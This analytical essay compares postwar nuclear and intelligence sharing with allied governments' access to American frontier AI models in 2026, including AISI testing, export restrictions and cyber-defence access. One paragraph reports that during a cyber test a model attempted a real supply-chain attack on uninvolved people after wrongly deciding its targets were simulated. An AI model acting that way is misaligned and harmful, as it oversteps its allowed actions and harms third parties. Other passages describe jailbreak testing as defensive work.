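Historians disagree most sharply about 1958. Lee emphasises Britain's own efforts, arguing that it built a bomb partly to become a serious negotiating partner and that the strategy arguably paid off. Once Britain had shown that it could make nuclear weapons and meant to, the Americans wanted as much control as possible over their use. Brown gives more weight to the alarm in Washington after Sputnik and to Macmillan's skill in exploiting it. He also attributes the long quarrel partly to human error, and concludes that such disagreements can last a decade even between fairly wise leaders acting in moderately good faith.

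The difference is one of emphasis, since Lee also mentions Eisenhower's election and the Soviet thermonuclear test of 1953. Baylis and Eames give her some support, arguing that scientific rivalry strengthened the relationship. Gowing's official history stops in 1952, so it can't settle what changed American minds later. But she concluded that Britain's decision to build the bomb was almost instinctive, the kind of thing a great power did, which makes it less likely that ministers saw it mainly as a bargaining chip. *The Long Wait* (Botti, 1987) follows several issues through these years, including information, raw materials and consultation over the use of American weapons. Separating these issues is useful because in 1958 Britain succeeded on information but did not regain its veto.

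West Germany, Italy and Turkey faced the same Soviet threat as Britain but received only information for training and planning, so the threat cannot explain why Britain alone got weapon designs. Britain had been an atomic power for five years before Sputnik without getting them, so its bomb cannot explain the timing. Britain's first megaton explosion could not have prompted Eisenhower's promise to seek a change in the law, because he made it about two weeks earlier, in October 1957. The test's success may have impressed Congress afterwards.

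On this evidence, Britain's bomb had more influence on what it received, while Sputnik had more influence on the timing. A serious objection is that Congress wrote the "substantial progress" test when only Britain was close to passing it. Legislators may have already decided to help Britain and then chosen a rule that fitted, in which case the bomb was less a cause than a convenient reason to exclude other countries. The later refusals to France are consistent with that reading. Still, giving Britain designs would have been much harder to justify if it had never built a weapon.

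### Problems with the comparison

Six cases are too few to test seven conditions properly. Several of the conditions also tend to occur together. For example, an ally with a lot to contribute is usually one the Americans depend on, and is more likely to have staff in American offices. Another combination of conditions could fit the table about as well.

The United States is the dominant supplier in all six cases. This makes them easier to compare, but some of the lessons may be specific to the United States, where Congress can overturn a president's promises. A supplier with a parliamentary system might behave differently.

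The cases also influenced one another. Anger over the Quebec Agreement shaped the modus vivendi, and the 1958 agreement was an attempt to repair the damage from the McMahon Act. Trouble with one ally could spread to another. According to a British file described by History Commons, the United States threatened to stop sharing information with Britain because of fears about security in Australia. Treating the six cases as independent would therefore overstate the evidence.

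Some of the table's entries may be wrong. Documents released in 2011 showed that secret American help to France began much earlier than scholars had realised, according to History News Network's *Documents from Nixon and Ford Administrations Show U.S. Assistance* (2011). A table drawn up in 2010 would therefore have had a different French row. New Zealand's row is still uncertain. Battersby and Ball compare accounts in which American intelligence "virtually ceased", shrank, or continued to arrive while New Zealand withheld its own. They date New Zealand's full return to 2006, whereas an American diplomatic cable dates it to 2009. New Zealand's agencies have released very few of their historical records, so outsiders cannot yet settle these questions.

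### The conditions that survive

The evidence supports five conditions, in this order:

1. Each side keeps producing something the other would struggle to replace, and can still withhold it. The contrast between codebreaking, ore and plant designs in 1945–46 is the best evidence, and the different treatment of Britain and Australia after their spy scandals points the same way. The modus vivendi shows why the power to withhold matters.
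2. For weapon designs, the ally can already make the weapon. American law has required this since 1958, though France shows that it isn't enough.
3. Legislators accept the terms, if the arrangement needs a change in the law or gives a foreign government a say over something they regard as American. This rests mainly on the contrast between the Quebec Agreement and the 1958 one, and UKUSA shows that it doesn't apply to everything.
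4. Specialists on both sides have a working exchange to defend. This seems to have limited the damage at Suez and after 1985, but much of the evidence comes from the specialists themselves, and they could not defeat the McMahon Act.
5. A common enemy gives leaders a reason to act. It helped to start talks after the Soviet test of 1949 and to finish them after Sputnik, but it did not keep sharing alive after 1945, and sharing continued after the Soviet Union had gone.

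## What access have allied governments had to frontier AI?

Allied governments have used American frontier models in three ways, and they can lose one without losing the others. Official testers such as AISI see models before release. Cyber defenders use a powerful model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. A ministry or hospital can pay for a public model like any other customer. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, draws a similar distinction and criticises the companies for setting each group's terms ad hoc. The US government also began to set terms in June 2026.

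### Testing by invitation

Britain founded AISI in November 2023, the same month it hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. At the summit, several leading developers made a non-binding commitment to let governments test their new models before release.

In April 2024 Britain and the United States signed the memorandum that linked AISI with its American counterpart. The two institutes said they intended to develop common methods, run at least one joint test on a public model and look into exchanging staff. The memorandum gave Britain no right of access to any company's models.

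Access therefore depended on what each company offered, and by 2025 some offered a lot. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, in non-public configurations, along with internal security information. The researchers tried to get past early versions of the safeguards, working with data from Anthropic's classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous content. Anthropic then changed its defences in response to their findings. Testers can still report flaws they find after launch, but attackers may already have found them.

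AISI was also useful to other governments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. Several of these bodies, and some American evaluators, use Inspect, AISI's open-source software, to run tests. In a dispute, Britain could withhold its testers' work but not Inspect, which anyone can copy. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that AISI faces growing competition from other public bodies and American nonprofits.

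### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company did not release it to the public. Anthropic instead gave access to a group of companies and agencies it chose, called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had a similar tool.

AISI was given access to Mythos as a tester. In April it reported that the model "represents a step up over previous frontier models" (MLex, *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds*). In May it published results for a newer version, which it had tested on its two cyber ranges, practice networks built for simulated attacks. The newer version completed one range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete the other, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah,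 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). So about a month after the launch, the British government knew from its own experiments that the danger was growing, and it could tell the public.

OpenAI held briefings for the Five Eyes governments that April. A company can warn officials about a new capability in a briefing, but the briefing does not let them check the company's account themselves.

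The European Union had more difficulty getting access, even though its AI Act gives the EU's AI Office legal powers to demand information about general-purpose models and to evaluate them. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos only in early June, after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). RUSI says that companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. AISI, which had no power to compel or punish anyone, was testing Mythos within days of the model's announcement. Its lack of legal powers may have helped it get access, but also left it without recourse when Washington intervened.

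### The ban of June 2026

On 2 June President Trump issued an executive order asking companies to submit their most advanced models for 30 days of government testing before general release. Chatham House says the period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it. Submission was voluntary, but the order put the US government ahead of every other "trusted partner". Officials were to use a classified threshold to decide which models the order covered, so allies could not tell from the published text which models they would have to wait for. On the same day, Anthropic announced that it was widening access to Mythos, including for European organisations.

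A week later Anthropic launched a new model in two versions with different safeguards, which it describes in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and passed questions on some risky topics to a less capable model. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers "in collaboration with the US government".

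That collaboration lasted three days. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an export control directive. It ordered the company to suspend access to both models "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

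Lutnick's letter cited national security and a reported jailbreak (a way to get past a model's safeguards). According to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly alerted senior officials to it. The jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read a body of code and point out the flaws. Anthropic replied that rival models could do the same and that defenders routinely used the technique. It said that applying such a standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but more than 80 cybersecurity leaders, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, made a similar argument in an open letter.

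The directive's legal basis was also doubtful. Export experts told Reuters it was unclear whether the Commerce Department could treat foreign use of a model as an export, since users access the model remotely rather than receiving a copy. The department backed down before anyone tested this in court.

The June directive may have affected allies as a side effect of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the two disagreed over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Anthropic had sued. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, responded to the directive by posting that "every passing day proves" he had been right to throw the company out. But the dispute cannot be the whole explanation, because later in June OpenAI, which was not in a public fight with the Pentagon, limited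 its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request.

### "Zero chance"

Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, spent the weekend after the directive trying to get British users exempted. A source close to Trump told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of an exemption. If that reflected the president's view, Britain could not get even a temporary exemption despite eighty years of intelligence sharing with the United States.

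Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said that AI capability was the "central question for our national security and defence", and pointed to the use of the best models in drones, counter-drone systems and cybersecurity. At the G7 summit in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the financial crisis of 2008. He warned of "model risk", the danger that essential services depend on a single supplier.

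Some accounts probably overstated the immediate harm. The Next Web wrote that hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had integrated Fable 5 into their work and lost it without warning. But the model had been on sale for only three days when Lutnick sent his letter, so few can have come to depend on it. They could also return to older Claude models or switch to a competitor. The lasting damage was to their confidence, because they now knew one letter to a supplier could remove a model overnight.

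At Évian the G7 leaders discussed, but did not agree on, a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that they also asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how such models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. RUSI says that when European leaders met Trump and the heads of the AI companies there, they did not discuss the directive and reached no firm conclusion. A scheme would have been more useful to allies than an exemption, since they might have known in advance who qualified and for what.

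The intelligence partnership kept working in the meantime. Digital Policy Alert's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued statement on cyber risks* (2026) reports that on 22 June, ten days after the directive, the cyber agencies of all five countries issued a joint statement on the risks AI posed to cybersecurity. The United States had just barred citizens of the other four countries from two of the most capable models. As at Suez, the specialists kept working, though here they had no evident power over the decision that hurt the allies.

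The US government eased the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to selected companies and agencies, all of them American. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the directive, and Fable 5 returned to the public worldwide the next day. Anthropic said it was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more organisations, including foreign ones. People with knowledge of the administration had correctly predicted that Trump would drop the restriction for everyone before making an exception for any one country, and Britain regained Fable 5 at the same time as everyone else.

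Chatham House doubted that the episode had made anyone safer. It argued that stopping a model just before release does not slow the work that produces such models, and that shutting out allied institutes weakens the evidence and trust governments would need in a shared emergency. The second argument is stronger here because Washington's stated worry was that an adversary might exploit a flaw in the safeguards, and allied testers were among the people best able to find such flaws.

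In July, during one of AISI's cyber tests, Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on, against real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the institute's own inquiry, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. An official in Washington could cite the incident as a reason to keep powerful models out of foreign laboratories, although American companies had such accidents too, and the inquiry gave every developer information about a dangerous failure.

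### America first in the queue

The home affairs and security ministers of the Five Eyes countries met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. In their communiqué, published in the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), they said they had "driven coordinated action and practical cooperation" on national security that year. The UK government's *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026) lists five priorities, the last of which is "artificial intelligence and national security". But interior ministers do not decide who may use an American model. The Commerce Department made that decision in June, and a White House office intervened in September.

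On 1 September, six days after the Sydney meeting, Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 for general use and Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. The accompanying technical report, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), describes their hacking skills as the strongest of any model the company had released, and names METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as an outside tester. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time Anthropic had left it out. Citing the *Financial Times*, Kelly says that similar American organisations did get it, and that the decision prompted fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

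Anthropic's announcement hinted that this was not the company's own choice. It said that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that Anthropic was coordinating with the US government to add others "as quickly as possible". On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic appeared to have complied, according to Stan, though neither company would comment. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to the Anthropic model.

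The request mattered immediately because both companies had launched models two days before the report. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) lists them as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, met Trump at the United Nations on the day of the launches.

A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were safe before companies shared new models with partners. The official also said the United States should go first "because they're American companies", and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

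The security argument has some force, since defenders need time to make repairs and every additional tester is another place from which a model might leak. But it only justifies letting American agencies test first, and the request could easily have shut Britain out of testing before launch altogether. If American agencies finish their review only shortly before launch, AISI gets no time to examine the model while the company can still change it. AISI can test the public version after launch like any customer, but it has then missed the stage at which Anthropic found outside testing useful in 2025. The official's other reason rests on the idea that the models are a national possession, and would apply however careful the British were.

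The official's claim about past policy is also hard to reconcile with the record. AISI had tested Anthropic's earlier models before their release, and publicly reported on Mythos in April and May. Perhaps American agencies had seen those models first and nobody objected to AISI seeing them next. Or the policy may have begun with the June order, which formally put the US government first, and the official may have made it sound older.

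On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. *The Straits Times* described this as a sign of a softer stance towards international work on AI safety. Two days earlier a new White House task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, a change for a president who had often dismissed binding safety rules. This makes it plausible that Washington had begun to take testing more seriously in general, and that Britain benefited. British lobbying may have helped too, though there is no public evidence of what Burnham said to Trump.

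*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that British ministers were already preparing to push for tougher security measures and international regulation of AI. This carried some risk, since they would be arguing for rules on the same American companies whose models they had just won permission to test.

### What has happened since October

Anthropic's next major release, of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, suggests that AISI's access really was restored. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the technical report published with the models, lists a section on testing by AISI in the report's chapter on whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic must therefore have had at least some of AISI's results by about the time of the launch, and AISI very probably had the model beforehand. This shows that AISI took part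 in testing again, but not that it received everything it had before September, such as models at several stages of development.

Cyber defenders now have a more orderly way to get access to frontier models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is open to all users, and organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes. An allied agency that applies still depends on Anthropic's judgement and on the US government continuing to allow access.

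On 18 November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that "voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release". They listed the lack of any legal power over access as one of ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety.

On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he was opening AISI's expertise to other countries. He also offered it to AI companies for independent evaluation of their models, and asked them to be transparent. Two days earlier he had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about what they were seeing in their research, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The government's latest budget had added £500 million for testing frontier models, for AI-based cyber defences, and for protecting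 schools, hospitals and councils.

This money should make AISI better at testing models, and so more useful to the companies and the US government, but it gives Britain no leverage to insist on access. AISI can teach other governments how to run tests, but it cannot pass on the models it examines. Smaller allies could therefore end up relying on Britain for testing expertise while still needing American permission to use the models.

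### Weeks in 2026 and years after 1946

The two interruptions affected the three kinds of access differently.

| Kind of access | After the directive of 12 June | In September and early October |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by AISI | Barred like other foreign use; AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July | No early access to Mythos 5.1 or, reportedly, to the models launched on 22 September |
| Cyber defence | Mythos 5 went back to selected American organisations on 26 June, and to foreign ones later | Mythos 5.1 was for American organisations only |
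| Ordinary use | Nobody could use Fable 5 until 1 July | No reported interruption |

The June directive was in force for 18 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the second interruption at 17 days, counting from the report of the request to the report of its reversal. But AISI had already missed Mythos 5.1 by 1 September, so it was without early access for at least 40 days. The two interruptions lasted about eight weeks in total, compared with the twelve years that the McMahon Act kept American weapon designs from Britain.

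The recent interruptions mattered more than their length suggests. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 after twelve weeks and Mythos 5.1 after ten, so AISI's forty-day wait for Washington to relent took up more than half of Mythos 5.1's time as the newest Mythos model. Forty days is also between a fifth and a third of the 4-to-7-month lead over open-weight models that AISI estimated, and defenders cannot recover that time. By contrast, the plant designs that Britain wanted in 1946 would still have been useful several years later.

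Britain also lost different things in the two cases. After the war it wanted to know how to make plutonium and bombs, whereas in 2026 it wanted to examine and use finished models that stayed under American companies' control. No ally is publicly known to have received the weights of a closed American frontier model or the methods used to train it, so Washington had no such sharing to interrupt. A fair comparison with the twelve years after 1946 would also have to count the withholding of weights and training methods, a restriction that has never been lifted.

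The restrictions of 2026 were imposed through a cabinet secretary's letter and a White House office's request, rather than by a statute like the McMahon Act. That is why they ended so quickly, and why a second could follow within three months of the first. In this respect they are more like the interruptions in intelligence sharing with Ukraine than like the McMahon Act.

The public record may also be incomplete. Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic's engineers have helped the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. If those operations produced signals intelligence, the NSA could have shared some of it with GCHQ under the UKUSA Agreement even while AISI was waiting for a model, and neither agency would be likely to disclose this.

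The allies' response may last longer than the interruptions did. Britain had already set up a £500 million fund for home-grown AI developers, and private investors were putting together another £1 billion for computing infrastructure. Around the time of the June ban, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans for what they called Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The European Commission had just proposed a package to build up European AI and the computing behind it. RUSI doubts that such efforts will bring full independence, and expects some countries to turn to Chinese open-weight models instead. When Attlee's ministers ordered a British bomb in 1947, they knew that the design, once proven, would serve for years, whereas a British company that matched Mythos 5.2 would have to catch up with newer models a few months later.

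## How does frontier AI information differ from nuclear and intelligence secrets?

The warhead designs and decrypted messages that Britain and America exchanged belonged to their governments, whereas frontier models belong to companies. Frontier models also lose their lead within months and are files that a thief could copy in full. These differences affect how much an ally can safely receive and how long both sides will want to keep sharing.

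| Property | Warhead designs | Signals intelligence | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | The state | The state | A company, which the state can restrict |
| How fast it goes stale | Over decades | Messages in days or months, methods in years | Models and test results in months, training methods perhaps more slowly |
| Whether a thief can copy it whole | The design, but not the bomb | Yes | Yes, including the finished model |
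| What the recipient needs to use it | Plutonium or enriched uranium, and factories | People who can interpret it and act on it | Chips and electricity for weights, very little for a test report |
| Whether rivals sell a substitute | No | Seldom | Yes, some months behind |
| What the recipient can give back | Designs, test data, nuclear materials | Intercepts, translations, sites for stations | Test results, chip-making equipment, military data, intelligence on attackers |

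### Company property that ages quickly

Private ownership adds a third party to exchanges between governments. Thurnherr warns that if a testing institute shares a company's secrets too freely, the company may stop volunteering them, and an institute without legal powers cannot make it resume. Private ownership also leaves the US government with more power to stop the sharing of AI than to start it. In 1946 the government itself controlled the plant designs that Attlee wanted. In 2026 it could forbid Anthropic to serve foreigners, but it would have found it much harder to make Anthropic give an ally something the company wanted to keep.

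A frontier model gives its owner a short lead. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind closed models in hacking skills, near the top of the range AISI estimated in July. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months across a broader range of abilities early in the year.

But a model's lead fades faster than the danger it poses. A model that can break into a badly defended network in April can still do so in December, when rivals have similar models. The danger shrinks only as defenders repair the flaws the model can find. Training methods may also keep their value longer than any one model, since a technique that saves computing power this year may also work on next year's model. Companies keep such methods secret, so outsiders cannot easily check how long they stay useful.

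No country could buy a warhead design on the open market in 1946. Today an ally that loses access to an American model can turn to a Chinese one, and the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says that the best of these reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does. They also cost less. At advertised prices, a long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that American export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. They are probably right about abilities that are already several months old, but a substitute that arrives half a year later is little help to a defender who needs the newest hacking model before attackers have it.

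The United States also has some influence over the substitute. According to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), it has reportedly considered restricting its own use of Chinese open models. If it persuaded allies to do the same, it would control both their main supply of frontier AI and their fallback.

Like nuclear weapons, AI also depends on scarce goods. Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts only one to three companies at many steps in the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list. CEPA, an American think tank, argues that allocating hundreds of thousands of advanced chips is more like a nuclear cooperation agreement than an ordinary export licence. The comparison works well for training, which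 takes chips on that scale, but less well for a finished model, because running a copy takes far fewer chips and a thief can rent them.

### One model, shared in different ways

If the US government wanted to tell Britain about a model like Claude Mythos Preview a month before the developer's announcement, it could start with a test report like AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. Mythos succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would defeat a well-defended one.

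A foreign laboratory that stole this report a month before the announcement would learn that such a model was possible and that its results kept improving as it used more computing power. The loss would matter only until the announcement made most of the report public. Thurnherr would treat unreleased results as cautiously as weights, which seems too strict for scores alone. The best precedent for sharing such a report is finished intelligence, an analyst's assessment without the raw material behind it.

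The appendices could do more harm. Detailed methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities might help a criminal do the same. A list of software flaws the model found would help attackers until users installed the fixes. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

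The second option is to let British testers use the model on the developer's servers. They might well get a version with fewer safeguards, as ExecutiveGov says CAISI often does. Someone who stole a tester's login could use the model to attack real targets until the company noticed and closed the account, perhaps within days. The thief could also train another model on the saved answers, which might be valuable for some months. The Thor missiles in Britain are the best precedent, except that a tester can use a model without asking permission for each request.

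Sharing the weights would be far riskier. A thief could copy them, strip out the safeguards and run them on rented chips, and neither government could get them back. The commercial damage would fade within months as rivals caught up, but the danger to hospitals and power companies would last until they had repaired the weaknesses the model could exploit, which might take years. Belfield wrote that no AI company yet met the third of the five security levels defined by RAND, an American think tank. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Companies may have improved since, but giving an ally a copy would still add another place to guard.

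The closest precedent for model weights is a complete warhead, which Washington is not allowed to give even to Britain. But someone who steals weights can make a thousand copies overnight, which is impossible with a warhead.

### Finished intelligence or a warhead design?

A report on what a model can do is more like finished intelligence than a warhead design. A country with the right materials can follow a design to build a weapon. Readers of a test report learn what to prepare for, as they would from an estimate of a foreign missile's range. The report can usually omit the testers' techniques without weakening its conclusions. The UKUSA partners similarly exchange translations routinely but withhold some methods.

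The "negative guidance" that American scientists gave France in the 1970s is evidence against this view, since it helped warhead designers without giving them a design. A test report could help a rival laboratory in the same way if it revealed which training methods had worked. But a report can leave that out. AISI's April report does not explain how Anthropic trained Mythos, and a hospital does not need to know that to protect its network.

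Test reports on frontier AI differ from intelligence because the developer being tested usually cooperates. Codebreakers hide their success from the army whose messages they are reading, whereas testers want a developer to know how they beat its safeguards so that it can improve them. Withholding the results from allied testers would mean fewer people looking for the next flaw.

American officials may nevertheless have begun to treat evaluation results as state secrets. A letter of 26 June from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites reports that officials had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Gizmodo, summarising *The Wall Street Journal*, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the order. CAISI still published its evaluation of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July, so the order may have been short-lived or may not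 have covered foreign models. If CAISI publishes less about American models, allies will depend more on what it shares with them privately.

### What allies can offer

Britain's most visible contribution is AISI. A UK government factsheet says that the institute's findings go to AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts. AISI argues that state testers' expertise helps them judge national security risks. By 1946 the Americans had absorbed Britain's atomic research, but AISI can offer new findings each time a company builds a model.

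But the United States has its own testers at CAISI, which had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. AISI's second opinion is therefore valuable to Washington but not essential, much as Groves valued the British scientists at Los Alamos but thought he could have managed without them.

Intelligence on attackers is harder to replace. GCHQ may spot a hacking group that the NSA has missed, and American AI companies are obvious targets for such groups. But Britain already shares signals intelligence under the UKUSA Agreement. If Britain withheld some to win access to a model, it would endanger an exchange it depends on heavily.

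Allied armed forces also have data that Americans lack. *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs* (Sofi, 2026) gives the example of the Australian navy's sonar recordings, which could help train military models. Sofi wants Washington to offer computing power in return, and compares this to bringing allied scientists to Los Alamos. The United States has about 74 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, by Sofi's figure, and its Genesis Mission opens government supercomputers to outside partners. The first 24 partners, announced in December 2025, were all American. The order creating the programme provided only for exploring international collaboration "to the extent appropriate", so Washington evidently did not think it needed allied data badly enough to make a firm offer.

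Data centres give an ally less influence than their size suggests. The ally can provide land and electricity, but it will probably use American chips, and owning the chips does not give it the right to run a closed American model on them. The Surrey researchers recommend running frontier AI locally as protection against a "foreign kill switch". Doing this with the best American models would require a company to put its weights in the ally's data centre, where they might be stolen.

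### Chip-making machines and the uranium of 1947

The United States needs its allies most in chip-making. According to AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), the Dutch company ASML ships all the world's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the most advanced chips, and 90 per cent of the next most advanced machines. In *South Korea and the HBM Bottleneck*, lambheart explains that South Korean companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly. An article from the MIT Center for International Studies argues that Washington cannot substantially slow China's technological development without the allies that make this equipment and memory.

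But being needed did not give the Netherlands much power. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan interviewed former American and Dutch officials about their 2022–24 talks on restricting ASML's sales to China. The United States could have used the foreign direct product rule, which lets it control goods that foreign companies make with American technology. None of the Americans interviewed cited fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason to hold back. They delayed mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances, and another president might not show the same restraint.

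Dylan, who used to lead policy work at AISI, concludes that a supplier has leverage only if the stronger country cannot easily replace what it provides, would lose more from a cut-off than the supplier would, and cannot force the supplier to back down by retaliating in other areas. These conditions also explain Britain's poor bargain over uranium in 1947, when Britain could withhold ore with little direct harm to itself but needed American aid too much to risk a wider dispute.

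ASML's machines are harder to replace than uranium ore, but the Dutch would find it harder to withhold them. Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, reports that less than 1 per cent of the company's revenue in 2025 came from Europe, so a cut-off would cost ASML much of its business. The machines also rely on American parts, including a light source from San Diego. Congress was considering a bill, the MATCH Act, that would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American export controls. If they failed, Washington would extend its own rules to any machine with even one American component. It had no such basis for controlling ore from the Belgian Congo, which contained no American parts.

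The Dutch talks are an imperfect test, because the Netherlands was resisting an American demand rather than asking for access to models. Several suppliers together might do better. The German Marshall Fund proposes a coalition of countries that control essential parts of AI supply to agree on export controls and standards for access. Britain would still have to persuade the Dutch, Japanese and South Koreans to risk their own industries partly for Britain's benefit. So far, no ally has a source of leverage that works even as well as uranium did in 1947.

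### Does the nuclear comparison hold up?

Many specialists doubt that nuclear history is a good guide to AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it and collected the main objections. Nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Inspectors can count warheads and measure uranium more easily than they can monitor software. Private companies lead AI development, which moves faster than governments usually do. People also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima left little doubt about the danger of nuclear weapons.

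Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, helps identify policies likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals seem less strange. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, America's 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A plan for AI that locked in one country's lead might fail for the same reason. This defence is reasonable, but the review's selection of works favours it. Hatz left out articles that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case, so the review probably includes few writers who dismissed the analogy outright. Most of the works also concern rivals, international institutions or domestic safety rules rather than sharing between allies.

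According to Hatz's summary, Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China found that more complex safety technologies took more trust and technical cooperation to share, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. One such technology is the permissive action link, a coded lock that stops people from arming a nuclear weapon without authority. The general idea is easy to explain, but fitting a lock to a particular warhead may mean discussing how that warhead works.

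RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes a similar danger in AI, where help with safety might also make a rival's models more capable. It suggests that Washington might do better to discuss risk management and incident reporting with China. Allies can go further because they trust each other more, but Ding's point still applies to them. AISI can learn a model's test score without learning much about the model. But to help improve the model's safeguards, AISI has to see how they work, and a company will show that only to testers it trusts.

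The objections apply most strongly to lessons that depend on physical scarcity. The United States could control enriched uranium one shipment at a time, but the release of model weights, as Hatz notes, has no direct nuclear parallel. Lessons about how governments behave are less affected because they don't depend on the physics of the bomb. Congress resented the British veto in 1947 because Roosevelt had promised it secretly, and Britain lost influence when the Americans no longer needed its scientists.

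Satellite navigation may be a better comparison for ordinary use of a public model than nuclear weapons or codebreaking, because the supplier runs the service from a distance and can switch it off. The Surrey researchers point out that the possibility of losing the American GPS signal was enough to make Europe pay for its own system, Galileo.

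## What terms would make allied access to frontier AI harder to withdraw?

Allied governments can test and use American models as long as the companies are willing and Washington does not object. Several writers have proposed firmer arrangements, and the nuclear and intelligence agreements contain terms that negotiators could borrow. The two restrictions of 2026 are a useful test of such terms because they worked differently. In June the Commerce Department issued an order covering every foreigner, while in September a White House office asked two companies to keep new models from AISI.

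### The main proposals

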